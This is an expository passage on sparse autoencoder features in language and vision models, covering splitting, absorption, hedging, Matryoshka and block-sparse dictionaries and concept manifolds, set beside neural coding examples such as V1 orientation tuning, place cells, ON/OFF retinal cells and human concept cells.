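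The 100 patterns were all the familiar short, oriented stripes. Other kinds appeared as the dictionary grew or the code became sparser. The largest and sparsest dictionary had 1,024 patterns, which fell into three families: long thin ridges, round blobs of various sizes, and gratings made of repeated stripes. The ridges covered all positions and orientations without obvious gaps, and the finest blobs covered all positions. The gratings covered only parts of their range.

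The short stripes of 1996 were therefore partly a product of a small dictionary. Larger dictionaries also learned new kinds of features, not only finer versions of the same stripes. Olshausen and colleagues suggest that the ridges describe edges and contours, while the blobs describe corners, junctions and the ends of lines. Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, found that dictionaries approaching ten times the input size could describe images as accurately as smaller ones at a lower L1 penalty, but were only modestly better at removing noise.

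What a blob signals depends on the other units in the dictionary. A long edge may overlap heavily with a blob, but if a ridge describes the edge better, the ridge becomes active and the blob stays inactive. If the dictionary had no ridges, the blob might well respond to the edge. Adding units can therefore change what the existing units represent, even if their patterns stay the same.

### Dividing a limited number of neurons

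Neurons take up space, so Alreja, Nemenman and Rozell (2022), in *Constrained brain volume in an efficient coding model*, gave a sparse coding model a fixed total of 1,200 neurons to represent 256-pixel image patches. Excitatory neurons carried the code, and inhibitory neurons controlled the competition between them. The dictionary lacked variety when there were too few excitatory neurons, and the network could not compute the code accurately when there were too few inhibitory ones.

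At one level of sparsity, the model rebuilt images best with 1,040 excitatory and 160 inhibitory neurons, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. Nearly the same ratio gave the sparsest activity and the lowest energy use. Sparser models did best with a higher ratio, and recordings from V1 fit that pattern. Mice had sparser activity than cats and monkeys, and they have between 5.7 and 9 excitatory neurons for each inhibitory one, compared with about 4 in cats and monkeys. The comparison is preliminary because it includes only one cat study and two or three monkey studies.

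The model treats all neurons as the same size and leaves out their wiring. It also takes the total of 1,200 neurons as given, so it explains how the cortex might divide them but not why it has that many. Still, if space limits the size of a brain's dictionary, that size need not equal the number of distinct things to see.

### How features split

Researchers routinely train SAEs of different sizes to compare what their latents respond to, but they can't enlarge a monkey's V1 to do the same with its neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an online journal, trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer language model. The smallest SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The next had three, and the largest had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting.

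One of the three latents mostly responded to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded some of the strings and found that it responded more to base64 that encoded readable text, a distinction they had not been looking for.

The split between letters and digits also matched a difference in the model's predictions. After a digit token, the model predicted something other than a digit, because the tokenizer would have grouped adjacent digits into one token. Similarly, a broad latent for "the" in mathematical writing made "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow, while a narrower latent for "the" in machine learning writing did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

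Bricken, Templeton and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". A smaller dictionary would represent roughly the same things with less specific latents, so its exact size would matter little. But they also noticed that latents could merge as well as split from one size to the next, which made the relationship between sizes more complicated than a tree.

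### The word "short"

The summary view is harder to defend when a general latent remains in the larger dictionary but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with a task that has clear right answers. They gave the model Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word such as "dog", and the model had to continue with D. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled examples) on the activation vectors at the new word. They then searched public SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the latent that best matched each probe.

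No SAE did as well as the probes. One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But this latent did not activate on "short", while another latent, which responded to variants of that word such as "SHORT", did.

The "short" latent had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. To find out whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues deleted latents one at a time. Deleting the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than deleting any other. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before deleting it, the deletion no longer had a significant effect.

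The model therefore had the information and used it, but the latent that anyone would label "starts with S" did not activate. This failure is called feature absorption. By the earlier criteria, the latent has a gap in its sensitivity, which a person who reads only the examples that activate it most strongly will never see.

Chanin and colleagues also counted such cases. They counted a case only if the letter's usual latents were all inactive, the probe got the word right, and one other latent, pointing partly in the letter's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in wider and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher, because this count leaves out cases where several latents absorb the letter together or the usual latent is weakly active.

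Some splitting is harmless. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Both are easy to label, and a researcher who wants a general detector for the letter can combine them.

### Why an L1 penalty favours absorption

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions $g$ and $s$, each of length 1. For the word "sand", we ignore everything but the first letter, so the activation is $g$. For the word "short", the activation is $g+s$.

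A dictionary with separate latents has the columns $g$ and $s$. A dictionary with absorption has the columns $g$ and $(g+s)/\sqrt2$, and its encoder rows are $g-s$ and $\sqrt2\,s$. The row $g-s$ gives 1 for "sand" but 0 for "short", so the first latent has a gap at "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly.

| Word | Dictionary | General latent | Specific latent | L1 penalty | Squared penalty |
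|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | Separate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "sand" | Absorbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | Separate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "short" | Absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

For "short", the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, so training favours the dictionary with the gap. In a version that Chanin and colleagues prove, the columns can have any length and the penalty falls to 1. In both versions, each small step towards absorption lowers the penalty, so gradual training can reach it. In a top-k SAE, absorption instead frees one of the $k$ places for something else.

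A squared penalty gives the absorbed dictionary no such advantage, since both dictionaries come to 2, but it does favour a compromise. If the specific latent takes over only half of the general feature, the activations are 0.5 and 1.12 and the squared penalty is 1.5. The general latent would then still respond to "short", but more weakly. The form of the penalty therefore matters for brains too. If each spike adds a fixed amount to the penalty, as with an L1 penalty, neurons could face a similar pressure towards absorption, provided that something limits the strength of their output synapses.

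The absorbed dictionary works only because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Rebuilding $s$ alone would require a negative amount of the general latent, which an SAE does not allow. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four perpendicular features. An SAE learned all four correctly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. Absorption was weaker when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, and the general latent then responded to the pair at 0.67 instead of 1.

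### Dictionaries that are too small

Absorption gets worse as an SAE grows, but small dictionaries mix features that tend to occur together, much as SAEs do when too few latents can be active. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect hedging in *Feature Hedging* and studied it first in an SAE with one latent and data with two perpendicular features.

When the features occurred independently, the latent learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent also included the second, about a quarter as strongly as the first. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second. This mixing happens because tilting the latent towards the second feature reduces the reconstruction error, as in the earlier example of "dog" and "leash".

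A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove this mixing when the specific feature always occurs with the general one, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs. A stronger penalty can help when the two features are only loosely correlated.

The true features of real language models are unknown, so the researchers tested for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If the old latents had been encoding parts of the missing features, they should encode less of those parts once the new latents are added. The researchers therefore checked whether the old dictionary directions shifted more along the new ones than along random directions.

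They did at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents. The shift was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. In a case study that added one latent, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most responded to "rel", the HTML attribute mainly used to make such links.

Changing the dictionary size therefore doesn't fix the mismatch between latents and features. In a small dictionary, a latent contains parts of features that have no latent of their own, while in a large one, a general latent misses cases that more specific latents cover instead. Both problems can occur in the same SAE, since the first, hedging, persisted even with 65,536 latents.

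### The search for a canonical set

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether an SAE of any size could find a canonical set of features. They called a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction error fell, the added latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already had that information and the new latent duplicated it. The cosine similarity between a latent's direction and those in the smaller SAE roughly predicted which would happen. For GPT-2, the paper classifies a latent as novel if its similarity to every direction in the smaller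 SAE is below 0.7.

Leask and colleagues compared a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents to one half the size and found that 657 of the larger SAE's latents were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smaller SAE was similar. On text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. A small dictionary therefore leaves some things out altogether, so it is a poor summary. Leask and colleagues never reached a size at which the error stopped falling. It fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, although the number of active latents stayed between about 35 and 44.

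The latents that were not novel mostly represented what the smaller SAE already captured, but with fewer latents active. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that come in three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe each object by activating two, one for its colour and one for its shape. An SAE with nine can instead have one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active. This lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41, as it did for "short". But here neither feature is a special case of the other. An SAE can merge colour and shape even if they are entirely independent, as long as it has enough latents for the combinations.

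"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The parts closely resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

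The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts leave a lot out, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Some parts also look more like associations than components. For example, the latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

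A direction that can be split into parts can still represent a single feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues pointed out that features with similar effects on a model's output should have similar directions. A model might recognise Einstein as one thing but store the result near "scientist", because both make some of the same words likely to follow. The stitching results, which are harder to dismiss, show that dictionaries of different sizes contain different information, at least for the two models and the moderate sizes that Leask and colleagues tested.

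### Convention or hierarchy

One reading is that latents are conventions, because a dictionary's size and penalty determine where its boundaries fall, much as a map's scale determines which roads are on it. The other reading is that features form a real hierarchy, with "punctuation" above "comma", and that each dictionary shows it at a different level of detail. Splitting would then be a fault of SAEs that can capture only one level, and a better method could recover them all.

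Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt at such a method. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary so that its first few latents must rebuild the input by themselves, as must a longer run of latents that includes them, and so on up to the full set. The reconstruction part of the cost becomes

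$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert h-\hat h_m\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat h_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes.

In the example of "short", suppose the innermost dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent. If that latent is active, the inner reconstruction has a squared error of 1, because only $s$ is missing. If it is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption would reduce the penalty by $0.59\lambda$ but add 1 to the inner error, so with a typical small $\lambda$ it no longer lowers the total loss.

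On artificial data whose features formed a tree, a Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree, while a standard SAE showed absorption. Standard SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories also showed absorption. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to words for girls and women, including the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had a separate latent. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and were better at detecting and removing chosen concepts, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. As the dictionary grew, the performance of Matryoshka SAEs also tended to hold steady or improve, while other SAEs often got worse.

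These results favour the hierarchical reading, because general and specific latents can coexist and the general ones are useful. However, the training objective rewards a general-to-specific order whether or not the model has one, and researchers choose the dictionary sizes. The innermost dictionaries are also small SAEs, so they tend to mix features too. *Feature Hedging* reports that weighting each dictionary about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved several scores, but its theory suggests that no single weighting can remove both problems for all features. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting also does not guarantee the same features in every training run.

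*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check for hierarchy without building it in. It defines a concept as a set of inputs and compares that set with the inputs that activate a latent. In a clean split, the old broad set divides into several narrow sets with little overlap. In absorption, the general latent's set misses part of a more specific concept. In a true hierarchy, the specific latent's set lies entirely inside the general latent's set.

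They applied this to 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and 168,964 tokens labeled by their opening letters. These labels are nested, since every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each label, they chose the latent with the smallest set that covered at least 70% of the label's tokens. Of 58,104 nested pairs of labels, only 0.8% had latents whose sets were properly nested. In 39% of pairs, both labels had the same latent.

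This figure somewhat overstates the disorder. The latent chosen for a general label usually covered most of the specific label's tokens, and requiring the smallest set can select a latent from another branch. For example, words starting with "tw" were matched to the latent for "w", because many latents respond to a letter anywhere near the start of a word. This mismatch is still informative, because the labels don't include the concept "has a w near the start".

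On this account, absorption also rarely fits the worked example, which assumes that a general latent loses words to a latent for a special case of the same feature. In nearly every case, the general latent and the one that took over a word each responded to inputs that the other did not. About half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latent didn't start with the letter. In one SAE, a latent for the fragment "st" took over hundreds of words from the latent for "s", but it also responded to "estanding".

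The relationship between two latents also changed with the number of active latents. When few were active, a general latent was active in only 41% of the cases that activated a more specific one. With more active, this rose to 91%, which looks like a hierarchy, and then to 99%, when the general latents also responded to unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made of overlapping clusters of points with no hierarchy among them. The sets of points that activated the latents still suggested a hierarchy because of where the clusters lay.

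Some latents do form sensible hierarchies. When the narrowest latent that covered most of another latent's tokens was fairly specific, the two made sense as a category and its member 70% of the time. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN fell inside one for news media. But for 87% of latents that had a broader one above them, the broader latent responded to too many things to count as specific.

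The evidence therefore favours the conventional reading of where the boundaries between latents fall, but not of everything that latents pick up. In base64, the model makes different predictions after letters than after digits, whether or not a dictionary has separate latents for them. The size of the dictionary and the form of the penalty largely determine whether such a difference gets its own latent, and which exceptions a general latent has. Some splits may separate only neighbouring ranges of a continuous variable, such as the angle of an edge, rather than two concepts.

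## Continuous variables spread over many units

The angle of an edge varies continuously, so if different units respond to different angles, the boundaries between them have to fall somewhere. V1 divides up angles in this way. Each orientation-selective cell fires most for one angle and less as the edge turns away from it. Its tuning curve covers only part of the range, but the curves of different cells overlap, and together they cover all of it. Neuroscientists call this tiling, and it is the usual way for brains to encode a continuous variable, according to Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*

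### Reading an angle from eight units

Suppose eight units prefer edges at 0°, 22.5°, 45° and so on up to 157.5°. (An edge at 180° looks the same as one at 0°.) When the edge is at angle $\theta$, the unit that prefers $\theta_i$ fires at this many spikes per second:

$$r_i = 40\,\max\big(0,\ \cos 2(\theta-\theta_i)\big)$$

Each unit's firing rate is 40 at its preferred angle and zero for any edge more than 45° from that angle. An edge at 30° makes four of the eight units fire.

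To recover the angle, we draw an arrow for each unit. Its length is the unit's firing rate, and its direction is twice the preferred angle, so that 0° and 180° point the same way. Then we add the arrows.

| Preferred angle | Rate | Direction of arrow | Rightward part | Upward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20.00 | 0° | 20.00 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 38.64 | 45° | 27.32 | 27.32 |
| 45° | 34.64 | 90° | 0 | 34.64 |
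| 67.5° | 10.35 | 135° | −7.32 | 7.32 |
| Total | | | 40.00 | 69.28 |

The combined arrow points at 60°, and halving that gives the exact answer, 30°, even though no unit prefers that angle. People can also make visual judgements finer than the spacing of their detectors, an ability called hyperacuity. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) attributes this ability to the graded activity of a whole population.

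A single unit is much less informative. The unit that prefers 0° fires 20 spikes per second for an edge at 30°, an edge at 150°, or an edge at 0° that is faint enough to halve its response. Making an edge fainter doesn't change the combined reading, because halving all four rates leaves the direction of the total unchanged.

This code is modular because each unit depends only on orientation. But no single unit represents orientation, and the band of angles that drives each unit is arbitrary, because the code would work equally well if we shifted all eight preferred angles by 10°.

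### Place cells mark arbitrary patches

Place cells in the hippocampus tile space in a similar way. In a small enclosure, each cell usually fires only when the animal is in one area, called its place field. Lian and Burkitt (2021) showed in *Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs* that sparse coding can produce such cells.

Their model hippocampus had 100 cells and received input from 600 simulated grid cells that differed in spacing, orientation and offset. At each of 20,000 random locations in a one-metre square box, the hippocampal cells inhibited one another until their activity settled. The model then adjusted its connections so that a few active cells could better reconstruct the grid cells' activity. Firing rates and connection strengths could not be negative.

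All 100 cells became place cells, with fields about 9 cm in radius. Their centres formed a roughly hexagonal pattern, and no point in the box was more than 8.2 cm from the nearest centre. On average, 5.6% of the cells were active at any location.

The model didn't need the regular lattices of grid cells to produce place cells. When Lian and Burkitt replaced the grid cells with 600 inputs whose firing varied smoothly but irregularly across the box, 90 of the 100 cells still became place cells. This fits evidence that place cells appear before grid cells during development and can keep their fields when grid cells are inactive. The model's cells also learned similar fields when connections could be negative.

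Position in the box is a real variable, but the patches where individual cells fire, called fields, are not real divisions of the box. With 10 hippocampal cells, every cell fired in several separate places. With 20, five cells had a single field, and with more than 30, nearly all did. Adding more cells made the fields smaller and closer together. The box stayed the same, so the number of cells determined where each field began and ended.

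Theory also gives a reason to expect tiling. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Sengupta and colleagues that, given unlimited neurons, place cells are the best nonnegative code for certain variables under an objective that preserves similarities between inputs. An optimal code for a real variable can therefore consist of narrow units that look arbitrary.

### ON and OFF cells

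The simplest way to divide a variable is between two units. In the retina, ON cells respond to light brighter than the background, and OFF cells respond to darker light. Neither type covers the whole range of brightness, because a firing rate can't go below zero.

Splitting a variable between neurons saves energy when the variable is dense, meaning rarely zero. Suppose a variable is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A single neuron that fires in proportion to it has an average squared rate of 0.33. We could instead use two neurons, one that fires in proportion to how far the variable is above 0.5 and one that fires in proportion to how far it is below. Their squared rates add up to an average of 0.08. The second neuron needs its own output connection, which the theory also penalises, but with the best choice of connection strengths the total penalty on firing and connections is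 still 29% lower.

Now suppose the variable is zero 80% of the time and otherwise spread evenly from 0 to 1. The single neuron is silent most of the time, so its average squared rate is 0.07. In the split code, the OFF neuron fires at 0.5 whenever the variable is zero, which raises the total average squared rate to 0.22.

Dorrell and colleagues worked out where the advantage changes sides. For a variable $I$ that is never negative, a single ON channel is best when

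$$P(I=0) > \frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets mean an average. For a variable that is spread evenly from 0 to 1 whenever it isn't zero, the threshold is 43%. In their simulations, the OFF neurons covered less and less of the range as the variable became sparser, and disappeared at the predicted point.

The result supports an older conjecture about why the retina splits its signals while many sparse cortical codes do not. It covers one variable with a linear readout, and Dorrell and colleagues tested it in simulations rather than recordings. The pairs of nearly opposite SAE latents may likewise be two halves of one dense variable. If so, it would be a mistake to label them as two concepts.

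### Concept manifolds in a language model

A language model also has to represent continuous variables, such as temperature, age and the year. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, hundreds of sentences that differed mainly in one such value, and compared its activation vectors at one layer. The vectors for days of the week lay around a circle, and the vectors for years followed a helix.

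Shapes of this kind are called manifolds. A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat when we zoom in far enough. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds out of many:

$$h = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the set of manifolds present, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ converts that position into a vector. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this becomes the usual assumption that each feature is one direction with a variable strength. A circle, by contrast, takes up two dimensions even though one number gives the position on it. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the shapes in real models meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

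The shapes seem to affect what the model writes. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the activations for neighbouring values and moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. As they did, the probabilities of suitable words, such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" for temperature, changed smoothly. The sentences followed fixed templates, though, so ordinary text may give less tidy shapes.

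### Why ordinary sparsity tiles a circle

An SAE could represent a circle with a few latents that span its plane and together rebuild every point on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Two latents would be enough if they could take negative values, but with nonnegative latents it takes at least three.

When the number of active latents is limited and enough latents are available, training tends instead to give each stretch of a circle its own latent. Suppose an SAE has eight latents pointing at equally spaced positions around a circle of radius 1. It can rebuild points on the circle with an average squared error of 0.05 by activating only the nearest latent. Removing that error takes a second active latent, which could usually reduce the total error more by representing something else in the text.

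Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, latents divide the manifold into patches with little overlap, so few latents are active at once. In dilution, larger sets of latents overlap and redundantly represent the same region.

To find out which happens in practice, the researchers trained five types of SAE, with either 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on Llama's activations from 500 million tokens of text. For each manifold, they picked latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variation, and scored how well the chosen set rebuilt the manifold. The score kept rising even when the set had many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which points to dilution. If the SAEs had captured a circle, for example, the score would have levelled off after a few latents.

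Individual latents had tuning curves much like those of neurons. Many responded to a limited part of a manifold, and their responses fell off smoothly and overlapped with those of neighbouring latents. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents whose activity repeated every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared what different SAEs had learned. The SAEs' dictionary directions matched poorly, as did their latents' activity on random text, but their activity agreed closely on inputs from a single manifold. The variable that latents jointly encode therefore meets the criterion of reappearing when learning is repeated much better than single latents do. Some of the disagreement between training runs may arise because the SAEs tile the same manifolds in different ways.

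### The shapes that each SAE design assumes

The boundaries between latents also depend on the SAE's design. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which inputs can activate a latent in three common designs, and therefore what shape a concept must have for one latent to match it.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent activates when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the model stored temperature along a straight line, such a latent could respond to all temperatures above 25°C or all those below 5°C, but it could not respond only to the temperatures in between.

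In a top-k SAE, a latent must also outrank most of the others. Its active region is a set of wedges spreading out from a point, and latents for hotter and colder weather can confine it to the middle. But a top-k SAE uses the same number of active latents for every input, which amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. A yes-or-no property may need one dimension, while the day of the week needs two. Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent was most active around the circle of days and found that the SAE with an L1 penalty had divided the space with flat cuts, while the top-k SAE had divided it by angle.

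Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no single SAE design will suit every concept. They built an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and report that it found concepts the other designs missed. On Llama, though, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance in activations, while the five standard types that Bhalla and colleagues trained explained at least 84%.

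SpaDE is one of several methods that describe an activation as a weighted average of landmark points. These methods work when the activation lies on one manifold, but they have trouble when it is a sum of points from several manifolds. If a sentence mentions both a day and a temperature, each landmark has to represent a combination, such as a hot Wednesday, and no subset of the landmarks represents the day by itself.

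### Grouping latents into blocks

Fel and colleagues tried to fit the dictionary to the manifolds by changing what a sparse code counts. They use the same definition of a manifold and add the assumption that each one lies within a flat subspace of a few dimensions. They then arrange the latents in blocks of $b$ and penalise the number of active blocks instead of the number of active latents:

$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert h-\sum_g z_gD_g\Big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\big(\text{number of blocks with } z_g\neq 0\big)$$

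Each $D_g$ holds the $b$ directions of one block, and $z_g$ holds their $b$ values, which may be negative. The size of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the position on the manifold. Once a block is active, using all of its dimensions adds nothing to the penalty, so there is no longer a reason to approximate a circle with a separate latent for each arc.

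Minimising this objective exactly is impractical, so Fel and colleagues tested three approximations. Two keep the $k$ blocks with the largest overall size, and the third shrinks every block and drops those that reach zero.

On artificial data made by adding up known manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of each manifold's variation on average, compared with about 53% for a top-k SAE. The comparison favors blocks because the data were generated in the way that blocks assume. It also scores one dictionary unit at a time, and a single latent can't reconstruct a circle, however well the SAE does as a whole.

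For real data, Fel and colleagues used activations from the vision model DINOv3 and calculated how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total covers which units are active, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits in specifying which units are active. Specifying which 16 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 148 bits. If each block had three latents and we specified the active latents individually, picking out 48 of 12,288 would take about 449 bits.

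With one of the three methods, descriptions were shortest when blocks had two to four dimensions. With another, the best size was between one and three, so the advantage over an SAE was less clear. Even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions, they used only about three on average. Fel and colleagues caution that the exact best size is uncertain because nearby block sizes gave descriptions of similar total length.

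They also studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues had found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, and researchers later used an SAE to find latents for most of the orientations in between. A single block of 16 dimensions covered all orientations.

The block contained more than a simple circle. As a test curve turned through 360°, a one-cycle component accounted for 59% of the variation in the block's output, a two-cycle component for 18% and a three-cycle component for 12%. A two-cycle component can't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180°, which may explain why some of the original neurons respond to both. To check that the extra cycles were not noise, Fel and colleagues replaced everything except the one-cycle component with random variation of equal strength. The two- and three-cycle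 components then fell to 0.04% each.

The best evidence that a block can match a real variable comes from an experiment with computer-generated lighting. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects while moving a simulated sun around and above them, then searched for blocks that varied with the light. One block's strength followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object at every height of the sun, and another followed the amount of shadow. The researchers selected these blocks because they fit, so some agreement was inevitable. But the lighting was a measured variable, and both blocks responded to all twelve objects, so the result did not depend on one object's shape.

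These successes are in vision. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly if applied directly, so the main evidence for interpreting groups of latents in language models is the tiling already seen in ordinary SAEs.

### Telling a family from an arbitrary split

Several latents can together represent a concept that none of them represents alone. If one latent responds only to the years around 1974, its neighbours respond to the years just before and after, and together they cover the century, the family is good evidence that the model represents the year. We should then interpret the group, and apply the criteria of selectivity, repeatability and use to the variable we can read from it. But grouping also makes it too easy to excuse bad latents, since almost any collection can be called a family.

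Such a family resembles the earlier example of five units that each respond to a random fifth of French texts. In both cases, each unit is narrow, the units rarely overlap, and together they cover something real. But the French units have no order. In a tiling, each unit covers a connected range, and units that are active together have neighbouring ranges. An intermediate value should also produce an intermediate pattern, as the edge at 30° did, so we should be able to fit a readout on some values and use it to predict others. We couldn't do this with the French units, because there are no intermediate values between random groups of texts.

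Finding candidate families is a separate problem, because an SAE provides no list of which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent gets a value $s_i$ of 1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the probability of a whole pattern is

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. A captured manifold should have mostly positive couplings and a shattered one mostly negative. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings, which makes the groups harder to find.

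The couplings clearly separated the latents for colours, days and temperature into three groups, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active given that another is. Comparing the latents' directions did not separate them, probably because latents for distant parts of a manifold can point in quite different directions. The test was small, with only three latents per group. When applied to a whole SAE, the method also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

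Couplings alone can't rule out an arbitrary split, because five units that divided French between them would also exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues therefore checked whether each group's activity varied along only a few dimensions. The order is also worth testing on fresh inputs, because picking the ten latents that respond most to years, in a dictionary of 32,768, will always produce latents that respond to years, and a few may fall in order by chance. Shuffling the years among the inputs and repeating the selection would show how much order chance alone produces.

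Another useful test is to change the dictionary size. When Lian and Burkitt increased the number of cells from 40 to 60, the place fields shrank and moved, but their centres still covered the box. Similarly, if a family of latents really represents a continuous variable, the same variable should still be readable from the family in a larger SAE, even though its members differ.

All of these tests depend on choosing the right variable. The latents that respond to years ten apart, such as 1964, 1974 and 1984, would fail a test for connected ranges if we ordered the inputs by year, because they don't respond to the years between. The same latents could pass if we ordered the inputs by the last digit of the year.

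## Neurons that respond to one person or place

Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe respond to one person or place, such as Jennifer Aniston or the Sydney Opera House, in almost any form, whether a photograph, a drawing or a written name. Researchers call them concept cells. The medial temporal lobe is on the inner side of each temporal lobe and includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and the entorhinal cortex. Identities have no intermediate values, unlike the angles of edges, so neurons cannot divide them into neighbouring ranges. Concept cells are the best evidence that a single unit can stand for something as specific as the words in Barlow's 1972 theory.

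### How researchers record single neurons in people

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings don't show where that is, the surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and wait for seizures, which can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record from single neurons during this wait. Each electrode is hollow, and a bundle of nine wires, each 40 micrometres thick, sticks out a few millimetres beyond its tip. Eight of the wires pick up spikes from nearby neurons, and the ninth is a reference. The patient's medical needs alone determine where the electrodes go.

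One wire usually picks up several neurons at once. Their spikes differ slightly in shape, so software can sort them into clusters. In a 16-minute recording from one patient's hippocampus, one wire picked up 17,439 spikes. One neuron produced 4% of them and responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin, while another produced 1% and responded to the Taj Mahal. The researchers could see the second response only after sorting the spikes.

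When the software can't separate the neurons, researchers keep the mixed cluster and call it a multi-unit. A multi-unit that responds to two people may contain two neurons that each respond to one person. This matters because most studies count multi-units together with single neurons.

### The 2005 study

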